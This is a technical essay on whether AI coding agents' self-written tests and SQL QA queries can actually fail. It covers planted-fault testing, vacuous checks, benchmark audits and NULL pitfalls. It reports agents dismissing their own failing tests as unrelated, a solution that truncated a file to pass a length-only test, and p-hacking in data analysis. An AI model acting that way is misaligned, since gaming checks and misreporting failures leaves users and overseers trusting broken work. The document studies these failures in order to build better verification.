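The detection rate matters because it determines how much a passing test should change anyone's mind. Suppose that before the test, the probability that the work is correct is *p*. The test never fails on correct work, and it fails on faulty work with probability *d*. A pass can then come about in two ways:

- The work is correct and passes, with probability *p*.
- The work is faulty and the test misses the fault, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

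The probability that the work is correct, given a pass, is the first divided by the sum:

P(correct | pass) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

For example, an agent makes 100 changes, of which 70 are correct. With *d* = 0.05, the test passes the 70 correct changes and, on average, 28.5 of the 30 faulty ones, so 71% of the passing changes are correct, barely more than the 70% of all changes that are correct. With *d* = 0.9, only 3 faulty changes pass, and 96% of the passing changes are correct.

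| Probability of correct work before the test | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If an agent is usually wrong, there is still considerable doubt about a change that passes a good test. With *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.9, nearly one in five passing changes is faulty.

In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, 713 stages that followed a failed stage ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden tests. If the agents' tests never failed correct work, a pass could not lower the probability that the work was correct, so that probability was at most 24.5% before the tests ran. The low rate may come from weak tests, the difficulty of building on broken code, or both, and this figure alone doesn't show which.

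Detecting a failure also doesn't help if the agent dismisses it. In 321 of 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent described the failure as unrelated or already present.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

In the formula, *d* is the chance that the generated test fails on faulty work. The falsifiability test measures the share of planted faults that the generated test detects. Using this share as an estimate of *d* assumes that planted faults resemble the mistakes the agent makes.

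Research on ordinary software gives some support for this. *Latent Mutants* (2025) treats a link between planted and real faults as established, and Xu and Tao cite a 2014 study by Just and colleagues, which found that suites that detect more planted faults also tend to detect more real ones. Such a correlation is enough to tell which of two suites is better, but it doesn't justify putting a measured 90% into the formula and trusting the result to two decimal places.

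Artificially injected errors can differ from the errors agents usually make. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classified 619 real failures of six computer-use agents, which operate desktop applications. Planning and perception errors, such as choosing records from the wrong year, caused 57.3% of the failures, while execution errors, which occur in carrying out an action, caused 19.1%. The paper estimates that execution errors made up 71.2% of an earlier dataset of injected errors.

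A mistake that the code and the test share is even harder to find. Suppose a model applies the false rule that no century year is a leap year. Its function returns false for 2000, and its test expects false, so the test passes. The test fails if someone plants a fault by removing the century rule, so the falsifiability test records "detected" even though the original function is wrong about 2000.

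Trail of Bits warns of the same problem when an agent writes tests to raise the detection rate. If no test fails when `priority >= 2` is changed to `priority > 2`, the agent can add one asserting that a priority of exactly 2 triggers an action. But the original line may have been wrong, in which case the new test requires the wrong behavior. The expected result has to come from the request or the specification, or from a person if neither settles it.

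### Checks that compare a run with itself

Hu and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind while building their benchmark. The experiment used office tasks on a simulated computer, involving calendars, orders, messages and spreadsheets, but the weakness it exposed is also common in tests of code.

A language model turned each task into a small program of connected steps, with checks on the intermediate and final results. Running the program on a fixed copy of the computer's data gave the correct value at every step. The researchers accepted 135 tasks and joined many of them into longer workflows, where a value found in one task became an input to the next.

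Many of the generated checks tested only whether a run was consistent with itself. Of the 135 final checks, 76 referred only to values computed during that same run. An invented example shows the problem. A workflow has to look up an invoice for $120, add a 10% fee and enter the total in a spreadsheet. The check is

total in the spreadsheet = 1.1 × amount that the run looked up

If the run opens the wrong invoice and reads $210, it enters $231. The check computes 1.1 × 210 = 231 and passes. It can detect a multiplication error but not the wrong invoice, because that mistake changes both sides of the comparison.

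To fix this, the researchers froze the checks. They kept the final values from the run under test and replaced every earlier value in the check with the known correct one. The example becomes

total in the spreadsheet = 1.1 × 120

The faulty run now fails, since 231 is not 132.

Suppose a project contains `is_leap_year`, and a test for `days_in_year` expects 366 if `is_leap_year(year)` is true and 365 otherwise. If `days_in_year` also calls `is_leap_year`, the test passes even when `is_leap_year` is wrong. Writing 365 for 1900 and 366 for 2000 into the test makes the expected values independent of `is_leap_year`.

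Hu and colleagues then planted faults in the intermediate values, for example by shifting a date by a week, leaving out a fee or swapping two names. After each fault, they ran the rest of the workflow and recorded a detection if a later check failed, the frozen final check failed, or the final outputs or stored data differed from those of the correct run (the divergence check). They did 17,857 such runs across 417 candidate workflows.

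| What exposed the fault | Runs | Share |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A check on a later step | 4,711 | 26.4% |
| The final check | 823 | 4.6% |
| Only the divergence check | 6,394 | 35.8% |
| Nothing | 5,929 | 33.2% |

A workflow stayed in the pool if the process detected at least half of its planted faults, and 327 of the 417 did. When the researchers left out both freezing and the divergence check, only 3 reached that threshold. The median detection rate fell to zero, meaning that the original checks detected none of the planted faults in at least half of the workflows. These checks tested whether the parts of a run agreed with each other, and the parts still agreed after a planted fault because the later steps computed everything from the wrong value.

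The figure of 3 out of 417 comes from removing both measures at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The table suggests the divergence check was important, since it alone exposed more than half of the 11,928 detected faults. Even after freezing, the checks themselves reported only 31% of all planted faults.

The experiment counted 5,929 faults as undetected because their runs ended with the same outputs and stored data as the correct run. For example, an order total that is wrong by a dollar may make no difference if the next step only checks whether it exceeds $100. Many of these faults are probably equivalent to the correct version for practical purposes, so the undetected third is not a count of dangerous misses.

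The divergence check requires knowing the right result in advance. The researchers could compute it because they had a reference program and a fixed copy of the data. A coding agent adding a new feature usually has neither. But for a refactoring, the old version of the program can supply the right results, and for a calculation, someone can often work out a few cases by hand. No agent took part in these 17,857 runs, so they measure the quality of the generated checks, not how well any agent works with them.

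### Requiring every check to reject something

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes making this a permanent rule. Each safety property of an agent runtime comes with a deliberately broken version that the checker must reject, which the paper calls giving the checker "teeth". The project's automatic tests run the checker on both versions after every change. If a change makes the checker accept everything, the broken version passes and the build fails.

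The paper applies the rule to its own runtime. A checker examined all 291 reachable states of a simplified model and found that three properties held in each of them. One is that no action takes effect without a permission issued for that action. The checker also rejected three broken models, one for each property, with shortest counterexamples of four, eight and five steps. It accepted a million artificial records of permitted behaviour and rejected one handwritten record of a bypass.

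These results show that the checker can fail, but they don't establish a detection rate. Three broken models and one bypass are a very small sample, and the people who wrote the checker chose them. The million legal records test only for false alarms. The model covers the system's coordination rules but not its learned components. The paper also doesn't compare projects that follow the rule with projects that don't.

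### Tests that reject correct code

A generated test can pass the falsifiability test and still be wrong. Suppose it requires the exact error message "Invalid year". It passes on the accepted version and fails when someone plants a fault, so the procedure records "detected". But it would reject another correct program whose message is "Year is not valid". The procedure can't find this error because it runs the generated test on only one correct version.

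The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, which many experiments on coding agents use for scoring. Its tests come from the developers who fixed the original bugs, and the tests sometimes require details that the bug report doesn't mention. OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 by having professional developers screen the tasks, and its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives overly specific tests that can reject correct solutions as one reason for doing so.

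The screening left many such tests in place. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject working solutions, which is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The rate among the remaining problems is presumably much lower, since models usually pass them. If correct programs could pass those 82 only by luck, a perfect agent would score about 84%. The leading models had reached 80.9% by then.

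NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, the intended successor, found serious problems in about 30% of its 731 public tasks. The causes included overly strict tests.

Tests that a model writes during its work are probably worse. *REAgent* (2026) counted a test script as correct if it reproduced the reported bug, passed with the developers' fix in place, and contained no failing regression test. With a simple prompt, 13% of the scripts met this standard. The paper's more elaborate method raised the share to between 23% and 46%. The rest include both scripts that don't reproduce the bug and scripts that fail on the fixed code, so these figures don't give a false-alarm rate.

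The error rates that Mohsin and colleagues measured for their untrained model's tests (30% of wrong patches accepted, 32% of correct ones rejected) show what both errors together do to a gate. Suppose again that 70 of 100 patches are correct:

- About 57 patches pass, and 84% of those are correct.
- About 43 patches fail, and 52% of those are correct too.

Passing such tests is still useful evidence that a patch is good, but a patch that fails them is about as likely to be good as bad. A gate that sends back every patch that fails would return 22 good patches along with 21 bad ones.

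To measure false alarms, a tester has to include correct work that looks different from the accepted version, and many test suites have never been run on any. *EnvOS* (2026), a test environment for computer-use agents, uses such work on a small scale. Its developers tried their checker on two valid cases that it had to accept and nine corrupted ones that it had to reject, and all eleven results were as expected. Eight of ten further cases exactly matched expectations fixed in advance. One miss came from a failure in the software that planted the faults. In the other, the checker correctly reported a second problem that the expected answer had left out. Two valid cases are too few to say much about false alarms.

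### Auditing a benchmark's tests

A benchmark can also make the opposite mistake and accept faulty programs. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, looked for such programs among 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. Their method examines each solution separately:

1. A language model sets up three copies of the project: one with the agent's solution, one with the benchmark's reference solution and one without any change.
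2. It splits the task description into requirements and notes which of them the existing tests cover.
3. It searches the solution for likely violations, such as code that no test runs or special cases for the tested inputs.
4. For each suspected violation, it writes a new test. It keeps the test only if the agent's solution fails and the reference solution passes.
5. A second model reads the test and decides whether the task description really requires that behaviour. It may not use the reference solution to settle this.

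The fourth step removes many tests with a wrong expected result. The fifth step is needed because a reference solution contains arbitrary choices, such as the wording of an error message, and an agent's program shouldn't fail because it differs in these.

| Benchmark | Solutions that passed | Refuted | Share refuted |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
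| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

One refuted solution was for a task that called for making compressed data smaller. The agent's program cut the last byte off the file, which made it smaller but unreadable. The benchmark's test compared only the lengths before and after. A test that tried to decompress the file would have failed.

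The overall figure of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the refuted solutions. Without DeepSWE, the figure is 18.6%. Anyone can rerun the test behind each refutation, but a language model still decides whether the task requires the tested behaviour.

The corrections lower the solve rate over all 8,862 attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%. If the audit found every faulty solution, the original tests rejected about 74% of the faulty attempts, and 66% of the attempts that passed were correct. However, Yao and colleagues did not audit the attempts that failed, so they restored no credit to correct programs that a strict test had rejected. On SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found flawed tests in at least 16% of the problems, that omission could matter more than the 61 refuted solutions.

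Auditing every solution is expensive, so the researchers also tried auditing up to three solutions per task and running any new tests on all the others. On the three benchmarks where they tried this, it cost about $4,000, or 15% of the full price, and found 72.4% of the 1,265 solutions that the full audit had refuted. But it refuted 1,863 solutions in total, and the full audit had also refuted only 49.2% of them.

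Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions. In the full audit, the second model judges each failure for one particular solution. In the reduced version, the same test then rejects other programs without further review, though they may be based on a different reading of an unclear sentence. The same risk arises when a runtime requires every later change to pass a test that an agent wrote for one change.

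## Whether a generated database query can fail

Coding agents write checks for data as well as code. For example, an agent that changes the script for importing a shop's orders might also write a database query that looks for orders without a customer. A generated query is a QA query if the runtime treats its result as a pass or a fail. Like a test, a QA query can pass whether or not the fault is present. This happens easily because most QA queries pass when they find nothing.

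### Why zero rows proves little

*Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025), a survey of data-quality tools, describes the usual check on rows as a query that negates the rule in its `WHERE` clause to select the rows that break it. The query may also count those rows. For the rule that every order needs a customer, the query selects orders without one, and the check passes if there are none.

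A query can also return zero rows for other reasons:

- Its filter contains a value that never occurs in the table.
- The table is empty, perhaps because an import failed.
- A join, which combines rows from two tables, removes the faulty rows before the filter reaches them.

The following query has a faulty join:

```sql
SELECT o.order_id
FROM orders o JOIN customers c ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.id IS NULL;
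```

A plain `JOIN` keeps only the orders that have a customer, so the last line can never match an order without one. A `LEFT JOIN` keeps every order, so the query can return those without a customer.

An empty result is a warning sign when a query answers an ordinary question about data. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), the runtime of an agent that answers business questions therefore verifies that each result contains at least one row. This check doesn't work for a QA query, which should return no rows when the data are good.

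*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that kept passing for about two weeks although some of its checks never ran. One of the databases it needed was not ready, so every check that read that database ended in an error. In the recorded run, neither of the two checks for false alarms ran, and only six of the eight consistency checks did. The gate considered only the checks that had produced a result, found no violations and passed.

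Jeon added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which makes the gate fail. Jeon also had the gate compare the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run. The next build failed on the same six of eight. This is one anonymised system, described by the person who worked on it, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

A runtime can take a similar precaution with a QA query by counting the rows the query is supposed to examine. If the `orders` table is empty, the runtime reports "not checked". However, the query with the faulty join can examine thousands of orders without reporting any. Jeon's repaired gate has the same limit, because it shows that a check ran but not that the check would detect anything.

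A long list of passes doesn't show that the checks can fail, either. *FlinkEval* (2026), a benchmark for SQL on streaming data, tests its synthetic databases with SQL assertions, and one run over 50 database designs passed all 4,207 assertions. Vacuous checks would produce the same result even if the data were bad. FlinkEval does require every table to contain data, which rules out one cause of an empty result. Its repair process also can't delete a check or turn an error into a warning.

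The runtime, rather than a model, should check whether the count of violating rows is zero. In an example from *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B checked a table to see whether everyone diagnosed with hypertension was over 40. It found no violating rows but still judged the statement false.

### A NULL in the customer table

Suppose the `orders` table contains orders 101 to 105, which refer to customers 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10. The `customers` table contains the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and one NULL, which is SQL's marker for a missing value. Orders 104 and 105 therefore have no customer. An agent might look for them with this query:

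```sql
SELECT order_id FROM orders
WHERE customer_id NOT IN (SELECT id FROM customers);
```

It returns no rows. In SQL, comparing anything with NULL gives "unknown", because the missing value could be anything. For order 104, the condition works out as follows:

NOT (9 = 1 OR 9 = 2 OR 9 = 3 OR 9 = NULL)
= NOT (false OR false OR false OR unknown)
= NOT unknown
= unknown

The `WHERE` clause keeps a row only if its condition is true, so order 104 drops out, and order 105 drops out for the same reason. This version finds both:

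```sql
SELECT order_id FROM orders o
WHERE NOT EXISTS
  (SELECT 1 FROM customers c WHERE c.id = o.customer_id);
```

For order 104, the inner query returns no rows because the comparison is not true for any customer. `EXISTS` checks only whether the inner query returned a row, so its result is always true or false.

| Order | Customer | Equal to 1, 2 or 3? | Equal to NULL? | `NOT IN` | `NOT EXISTS` |
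| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 101 | 1 | true | unknown | false | false |
| 102 | 2 | true | unknown | false | false |
| 103 | 3 | true | unknown | false | false |
| 104 | 9 | false | unknown | unknown | **true** |
| 105 | 10 | false | unknown | unknown | **true** |

A primary key can't contain NULL, so this wouldn't happen in a customer table whose primary key is `id`. It can happen in an imported table without constraints, or when the inner query reads an optional column of another table.

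Without the NULL, both queries return orders 104 and 105, so an agent that tries its `NOT IN` query on a small sample with no NULLs will see it work. Later, a single bad import can add a NULL, and the query will then return no rows without raising an error. A falsifiability test on the original sample would miss this problem, so the runtime has to run the test on current data and repeat it when the data change.

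The same logic affects simpler filters. *Your AI Agent's SQL Is Correct. The Answer Is Still Wrong*, a software vendor's essay with no measurements, gives the example of 1,000 subscriptions, of which 500 are active, 200 are cancelled and 300 have a NULL status. A filter for subscriptions that are cancelled or not cancelled returns only the 700 that have a status. A QA query for any status other than "active" or "cancelled" would return zero rows, even though 300 statuses are missing.

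### Breaking one real row

The runtime can test a QA query by breaking a row and checking whether the query reports it:

1. Make a copy of the current database and open a transaction on it. A transaction is a group of changes that the database can undo together.
2. Run the query on the unchanged copy and save the result.
3. Choose a real row that obeys the rule, and change it so that it doesn't. For example, `UPDATE orders SET customer_id = 999 WHERE order_id = 101` gives order 101 a customer who doesn't exist.
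4. Run the query again and require at least one row that was not in the first result.
5. Roll back the transaction, run the query once more and require the first result again.

The runs in steps 2 and 5 are the control. Their "clean" data contain no planted faults but may contain real ones, such as orders 104 and 105.

The table shows what happens with five possible queries.

| How the query looks for faulty orders | Before the change | After the change | Result |
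| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| `NOT IN` | None | None | Vacuous |
| Plain `JOIN`, then `c.id IS NULL` | None | None | Vacuous |
| `customer_id IN (9, 10)` | 104, 105 | 104, 105 | Vacuous |
| `NOT EXISTS` | 104, 105 | 101, 104, 105 | Detected |
| `customer_id > 3` | 104, 105 | 101, 104, 105 | Detected |

The third query, which an agent might write after noticing the two bad orders, shows why the runtime has to require a new row. The query returns rows after the change, but they are the same rows as before, and it would miss every future fault of this kind.

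The test should also break a row that the query doesn't already report. In *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026), researchers planted vague words in 36 written requirements and counted a detection only if the checker reported more problems than in the original. It detected 17. It missed the others because the original already broke the same rule, so the added word produced no new finding. Similarly, breaking order 104 a second time would not add a row to the query's results.

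The last query in the table has the wrong rule and passes the test only because the highest real customer number happens to be 3. To expose the error, the runtime can use a separate transaction to add a customer 4 with a valid order, and require the query not to report that order.

*VerifierBench* (2026) describes a failure of this kind. GPT-6 Astra, running in Claude Code, wrote a program to check solutions to a banking task. The program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted actions omitted a harmless lookup. The agent had tested the program during development but never confirmed that it accepted a complete valid solution.

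The copy is useful even when the transaction can be rolled back, because a rollback undoes only changes to the database. It can't unsend an email that an update automatically triggered. An open transaction on a live database can also block other users who need the same row. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) similarly instructs agents to run checks that change data on a copy or a temporary database, clean up, and then recheck the final state. *Nidus* (2026) applies each proposed change to an in-memory copy of an engineering project's records, runs its checks on that copy, and then discards it.

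Sometimes the database rejects the change the runtime makes to invalidate a row. For example, a foreign-key constraint blocks orders that refer to unknown customers. The runtime should then record the query as "not testable". The project hardly needs the query while the constraint is active.

A "detected" result shows only that the query catches the kind of fault the runtime planted. An order can also lack a customer because its `customer_id` is NULL. `NOT EXISTS` reports such an order and `NOT IN` doesn't, even when the customer table has no NULL IDs. The report is a false alarm if the shop allows guests to order without an account.

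### Why the agent should not invent the faulty row

It would be easier to let the agent insert a faulty row of its own. Suppose the rule is that every shipped order has a shipping date, and the agent writes this query:

```sql
SELECT order_id FROM orders
WHERE status = 'Shipped' AND shipped_on IS NULL;
```

The database, however, stores the status as `shipped`. In PostgreSQL, which distinguishes capital letters by default, the query matches none of the real orders.

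| Planted fault | Status in that row | Does the query return it? | Result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The agent inserts an invented order without a date | `Shipped` | Yes | Detected |
| The runtime removes the date from a real shipped order | `shipped` | No | Vacuous |

The agent wrongly assumed that the status has a capital letter and wrote both the query and the invented row that way, so the query matches the invented row but not the data in the database. A test can share a mistake with the code it checks in the same way. A real row doesn't depend on the agent's assumptions, and its other columns also contain realistic values.

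If the runtime uses the query's own filter to choose a real row, it finds no order with the status `Shipped`. It should then report that it found no row to break, because an empty result strongly suggests that the filter is wrong.

Picking a row at random doesn't work either, since an order that hasn't shipped may have no shipping date. In *Empty Intersection* (2026), a case study of stored sensor data, two decisions depended on only 32 of 194,620 rows. A random pick would find one of those rows about once in 6,000 attempts, and the rest would make a working query look as if it could not fail.

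Someone therefore has to define which rows the rule covers, separately from the query. A list of the status values in the table, with the number of rows for each, is often enough for a person to see the problem. If the list includes both `shipped` and `Shipped`, the runtime should break one row of each kind. If it breaks only a `Shipped` row, a query that matches only `Shipped` will pass the test and still miss the `shipped` rows.

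A new table may have no real rows yet. Testing with an invented row is then better than not testing, since it would still expose the faulty join. But the runtime should repeat the test once real data arrive.

### Planting faults in the query

An older technique changes the query instead of the data. According to *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation* (2026), researchers introduced it for SQL in 2006, but few people use it. A tool alters a correct query, for example by dropping a condition, and runs both versions on the same test data. If the results are identical, the data can't reveal that mistake.

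*DatalogBench* (2026) did this with 136 reference programs in Datalog, another query language. Of the 1,521 altered programs that compiled, the test data distinguished 1,440 (94.7%) from the reference programs. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) uses deliberately careless solvers for the same purpose, including one that drops a condition and one that ignores a join. If a careless solver still gets the right answer, the question doesn't distinguish careful work from careless work.

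These methods assume that the original query is correct and test the data. With a QA query, the query itself is in doubt.

Testing generated checks with faults in the data is less common. *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (2025) uses four kinds of data fault, such as added outliers, to test generated assertions for Python notebooks. It leaves out missing data because that usually makes a notebook crash. In SQL, a missing value can make a working check vacuous without causing a crash, so a test of QA queries should include missing values.

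### Removing the signal from a dataset

No one seems to have published measurements of how often agents write vacuous QA queries, or how many of these the procedure above would expose. In a related experiment, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) changed the data to see whether an agent's conclusion would change too. Their paper, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether soccer players with darker skin receive more red cards. The agent analysed the data and answered with a number from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

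For comparison, they shuffled every column of each dataset independently. This keeps the values but destroys any relationship between columns, so a competent analyst should no longer find one. They also made five changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic ones or telling the agent which answer to expect. They ran each change 20 times on the real data and 20 times on the shuffled data, which gave 100 answers for each.

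They then applied two checks. The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check compares the distributions of answers on the real data, *f*, and on the shuffled data, *g*:

overlap = ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*

The overlap is 0 if the two distributions are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

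Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining dataset, on class sizes in California schools, passed only the Yes check. Its average answer was 55.8, slightly higher than the 53.5 for a dataset on mortgage lending, but its overlap was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for mortgages. Judged by the average alone, the schools result would have looked at least as trustworthy as the mortgage result.

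Rewolinski and colleagues report that a single run could produce a positive conclusion in any of the 11 datasets, but that such a conclusion was poorly supported in six. For five of those six, the average answer was already "no", which may well be correct. The schools dataset is the only one where repeated runs leaned towards "yes" but the comparison with shuffled data gave reason to doubt that answer. The cut-off of 0.2 is also a choice, and the experiment used one main agent on datasets that its model may have seen in training.

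In some runs, the agent found a strong relationship even in shuffled data. It had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest *p*-value. A model's estimates of a conclusion's stability correlated only weakly with the actual variation between runs (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data).

This experiment and the test of a QA query both change the data and check that the result changes. Shuffling removes something from the data, so the agent should stop answering "yes", whereas the QA test adds a fault by breaking a row, so a new row should appear in the query's result. Rewolinski and colleagues needed 200 agent runs per dataset, while the QA test takes three runs of one query and no model call.

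Shuffling the `customer_id` column wouldn't work as a test for the orders example, because the column would still contain 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, and two orders would still have no customer. A fault has to match the rule that the query is supposed to check.

### Checking generated SQL without a reference answer

Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, studied a closer problem, which is whether a generated query answers the user's question when nobody has supplied a correct query for comparison. They took questions from three public benchmarks and had a strong system write a query for each. They then tested three methods of accepting or rejecting queries, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro:

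- **Direct critique.** The model reads the question and the query and judges whether they match.
- **Round trip.** One call translates the query back into a question without access to the original, and a second call compares the two questions.
- **Synthetic execution.** The model invents a small database and the correct answer to the question. Ordinary software runs the query on that database, and the method accepts the query if the results agree.

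| Method | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected | Average time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% | 8 seconds |
| Round trip | 65.8% | 15.8% | 41 seconds |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% | 51 seconds |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% | – |

The combination of methods in the last row flags 64% of errors, which is the paper's main result, but it also rejects almost a third of the correct queries.

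These rates depend on the benchmarks' own reference queries, and many of those are wrong. One reference query looks up New York for a question about fires in North Carolina. Alrashed and colleagues examined 90 reference queries that synthetic execution had rejected and found that in 63 cases the query was wrong or the question was ambiguous. After correcting for this, they estimate that synthetic execution accepts about 41% of wrong queries (99% confidence interval 33% to 50%) and rejects about 4% of correct ones (2% to 9%).

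Using synthetic execution as a gate raised the share of correct answers from 73.0% to 79.5%, but the system then answered only 72.2% of the questions. Requiring all three methods to accept raised the share of correct answers to 83.1% but reduced the share of questions answered to 59.2%. These figures use the uncorrected labels.

Synthetic execution, like the test of a QA query, runs the query on data with an expected result, but the model invents both the data and the result. In the orders example, it might create customers 1 and 2 and one order each from customers 1, 2 and 7, with the order from customer 7 as the expected result. The `NOT IN` query would return that order and pass, because the invented customer table contains no NULL. Alrashed and colleagues ask the model for edge cases such as missing values, but they acknowledge that it may not cover them all.

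The mistake with `Shipped` could also go undetected if the model repeats it in the invented data. This is less likely than with a table definition alone, because the method also receives example values from the real columns.

Synthetic execution can find errors that a single broken row would miss. It compares the whole result with an expected answer, so it would reject a query that returns the faulty order along with several good ones. It would be reasonable to use synthetic execution to test the query's logic and a broken real row to test whether the query fits the actual data. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on QA queries.

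### Planted errors and real ones

A query that passes such tests may still miss the faults that occur in practice. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) measured this gap in a system that answers questions with SQL and withholds answers it rates as doubtful. The researchers planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in answers labelled correct. The system withheld every answer containing one of the four kinds that fixed rules checked for. For the other four kinds, which a language model judged, it withheld 70% to 90%.

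The system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had actually produced. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers before anyone had planted an error in them, so it was not much more likely to withhold a real error than a correct answer. The paper recommends reporting the rates for planted and real errors together.

The fixed rules probably did so well because the researchers planted exactly the errors the rules look for. Likewise, a QA query may detect the customer number 999 every time and still miss the damage a faulty import causes.

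*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* reports results without planting errors. Its checks include whether a query applied the required filters and period. They rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed in a separate validation set. The paper notes that its two layers of checks use the same definitions of business terms, so an error in a definition can get past both.

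### Combining the three measures

A runtime could combine this test with the checks described earlier. When the agent adds or changes a QA query, a post-change check would break a row in a copy of the database and record whether the query detects it. When the agent later tries to import orders into the live database, a pre-action check would first run the import on a copy. It would block the command if the query reported new faulty orders in the copy, or if the query had never passed the broken-row test.

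As of October 2026, there appears to be no published proposal that joins checks at the execution boundary, checks after file changes and falsifiability tests for QA queries. Several proposals contain some of the parts:

- *Bounded Loops* (2026) comes closest. It limits an agent's spending before a run, allows only an external check to end a step, and plants faults to measure what its checks detect. Its limit before the run concerns cost, however, and its subject is the agent's loop rather than database queries.
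- *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, a position paper, argues that the runtime should block dangerous actions and also demand evidence, such as test runs and file differences, before it accepts finished work. A vacuous query would supply such evidence without having checked anything.
- The Soteria system of He and colleagues blocks some tool calls and requires the agent to read files back after writing them, but it doesn't test QA queries with planted faults.

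There is therefore no measurement of the full combination's effect. An experiment would have to compare agents with and without the combination on tasks where the data contain real faults, and count the faults that reach the live database and the valid imports that the gate blocks.
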